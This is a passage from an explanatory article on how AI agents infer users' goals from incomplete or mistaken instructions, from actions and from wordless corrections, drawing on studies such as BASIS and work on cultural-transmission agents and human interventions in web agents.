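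The drop is that large partly because the researchers left out so much, so it isn't an estimate of how often agents fail in ordinary use. Their review of 100 failed attempts is more informative. In 72 of them, the agent mishandled evidence about the missing requirements. In 21, it ran a check that displayed the problem but never fixed it. Similarly, Goel and colleagues' kitchen agents often identified their partner's task correctly but still chose an unhelpful task for themselves.

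Some of the shortfall comes from how agents treat the instruction. Liu and colleagues compared a version that treated the instruction as the complete specification with one whose prompt described it as evidence about what the user needed. The second version met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on the first attempt. Most of the evidence it used came from the project rather than from the user's actions. A kitchen agent can find the same kind of evidence in the order tickets, the number of bowls laid out and the half-empty carton of cream.

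### Requests that rest on a false belief

A clear request can also fail to get a person what she wants because she is wrong about the situation. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who sees an error message about a missing package and asks an agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment and can't find it, so reinstalling it doesn't fix the error.

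Ruan and colleagues examined recorded coding sessions and judged about 47% of the instructions incomplete or incorrect. The agents noticed and changed what they did in only 19.1% of those cases. In the other cases, most agents followed the instruction literally or just asked for clarification.

The 47% only weakly supports the 56% found by Liu and colleagues, because the two studies share several researchers and draw on the same collection of sessions. It is also lower, even though it includes incorrect instructions as well as incomplete ones. The two teams must have counted differently, so neither figure is precise.

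In one of Ruan and colleagues' test cases, a home cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water, as if it were a stock concentrate, and asks for help when it won't dissolve. One model suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to make them mix. Another identified that she had misunderstood the ingredient and explained how to prepare it.

The full test has 390 such scenarios. The table gives the average scores of GPT-5.6-Sol's solutions over four subject areas, calculated from the published results.

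| What the model received | Average solution score |
|---|---|
| The request and what the user had seen | 24 |
| The same, with a prompt to infer the user's beliefs first | 37 |
| The same prompt and five turns of earlier interaction | 60 |
| The same prompt and ten turns | 68 |

The record of earlier interactions helped far more than the prompt. But one language model wrote those interactions to contain evidence about the user's beliefs, and another scored the answers, so real conversations may help less.

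False beliefs distort actions as well as instructions. A cook who goes to the left-hand crate because the onions were there yesterday discovers her mistake when she gets there. If she instead sends her partner to fetch what is in that crate, he finds tomatoes, and unless he works out that she meant onions, she learns of her mistake only when he comes back with them.

### An agent with no human language

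An agent that learned by trial and error in a simulated world may not understand any human language. It can still infer goals from actions, adapt to a partner's habits, and ask a question by holding up an object, such as an onion. But people can't tell it about rules, reasons or future plans. Unlike a language model, it also can't propose possible goals without being given a list.

*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) shows how much such an agent can learn by following someone. The agents move around a simulated landscape containing several coloured spheres. An agent earns a point for each sphere it enters in the right cyclic order and loses a point for entering a wrong one. The order changes from game to game, and the agent doesn't know it, but an expert in the same landscape does. With five spheres, an order picked at random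 has a one in twelve chance of being right.

The researchers measured how much an agent had learned from the expert with this formula:

$$\text{CT} = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{A_{\text{half}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

*E* is the expert's score. The three *A* terms are the agent's scores when the expert is there for the whole game, for the first half, and not at all. An agent that scores zero when the expert is never there gets ½ + ¼ = 0.75 if it follows the expert perfectly but forgets the order as soon as the expert leaves. If it remembers the order and carries on by itself, it gets 1.

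During training in a simple landscape, the agent first learned to follow, and its value rose to 0.75. Then it learned to remember, and the value approached 1. After that, the agent learned to discover the order for itself by experimenting, so the value fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising.

For this to work, the agent needed a memory, an expert to watch, and an extra training task of predicting where the other player was. Removing any one of these left it with a score of zero. Without the prediction task, it treated the expert as background noise. Agents learned better when the expert sometimes disappeared during training, so that following was no longer enough. In complex landscapes, the researchers also had to widen the range of training tasks gradually. The finished agents could follow a human player in unfamiliar landscapes, although they had trained only with programmed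 experts.

An earlier version of the study, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), tested how closely the agent copies. Every correct order also works in reverse, so the expert could demonstrate either direction. In 1,000 trials, the agent used the demonstrated direction in every cycle it completed. But when the expert started making mistakes halfway through a game, the agent kept following. It had learned to do what the expert did, without distinguishing that from what the expert was trying to do.

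These agents never had to do what someone else wanted. The order of the spheres is part of the landscape, and each agent collects points for itself. A similar agent in a kitchen could follow the cook for one batch of soup, learn to add onions, stock and cream in that order, and repeat this after she had gone home. It would have no reason to notice that she wanted tomato soup the next day. The agents in the study also had to learn only a route, and location is one of the things actions convey best.

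### Correcting without words

Someone working with an agent that has no language also has to correct it through action. She can undo what it did, get in its way, take over, or stop it, and each of these actions can mean quite different things.

| Correction | Kitchen case | One possible meaning | Another possible meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing | She takes the onions out of the pot | She wants a different soup | The stock wasn't hot enough yet |
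| Blocking | She stands in front of the fridge | The agent shouldn't open it | She is looking for the milk |
| Taking over | She takes the knife and goes on chopping | The agent was cutting badly | She has a free hand and wants to finish sooner |
| Stopping | She presses the agent's stop button | The agent was about to do damage | Someone is walking past with a hot pan |

Her next actions often show whether the agent was cutting badly. If she recuts its slices, it was, but if she carries on at the same thickness, it probably wasn't. An agent should therefore wait a few steps before drawing a conclusion from a correction. When she tells it to stop, however, it should obey immediately, whatever her reason. It may then get no further evidence of that reason, because she might leave it switched off.

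*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) examines why people intervene while an agent is working. Twenty participants each did 20 tasks on websites with an agent they could pause or override at any time. They intervened for three main reasons. The first was to correct an error, such as the agent choosing a filter before the search was finished. The second was to express a preference. They said they often hadn't specified things like a brand of toothpaste until they saw the agent choosing one they didn't want. The third was to help the agent with something it couldn't handle, such as a captcha, or to keep control of a step where a mistake might be permanent.

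An agent that assumes every takeover means it misunderstood the goal will often be wrong. In the captcha example, the agent had the right goal and only needed help. In the toothpaste example, the agent may have followed the instruction perfectly, and the person added the missing detail only because she was watching. Working together can therefore also help people discover what their instructions should have included.

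People also differ in how readily they step in. Guo and colleagues sorted their participants into four groups:

- Hands-off users rarely intervened.
- Hands-on users did so often and kept swapping control with the agent.
- Collaborative users stepped in briefly, earlier in the task, and handed control back.
- Takeover users stepped in seldom and late, and then usually finished the job themselves.

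The same correction is stronger evidence from some people than from others. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 10% of its steps, and two cooks intervene at the rates below (all numbers are invented).

| Cook | Steps in after a mistake | Steps in without a mistake | Probability of a mistake if she steps in | Probability of a mistake if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | 20% | 2% | 53% | 8% |
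| Hands-on | 90% | 50% | 17% | 2% |

The agent has more likely than not made a mistake if the hands-off cook takes the knife, but probably hasn't if the hands-on cook does. The agent shouldn't read the hands-off cook's silence as approval, because the chance of a mistake has only fallen from 10% to 8% (last column).

Guo and colleagues trained language models to predict when a person would intervene, and the training improved their accuracy by over 60%. In a user study, people rated a web agent with this ability 36.8% more useful. The models predict only whether someone will intervene at a given step, so the agent still has to work out what the intervention means.

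Even a correction in words can leave its scope unclear. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a simulated user described what had gone wrong after each failed attempt, for example that a customer had paid twice. The eight leading models fixed only 37% to 59% of the reported problems by their next attempt. Most often, they repaired the case the user mentioned and left the underlying rule broken.

A wordless correction gives the agent even less information. If the cook takes a bowl off a shelf where the agent has just put it, she may object to keeping that bowl there, to keeping anything on that shelf, or to clearing up before the guests have left. The agent would have to try several more placements to find out which. If she says "too high" as she takes the bowl down, the agent can put the plates on a lower shelf too.
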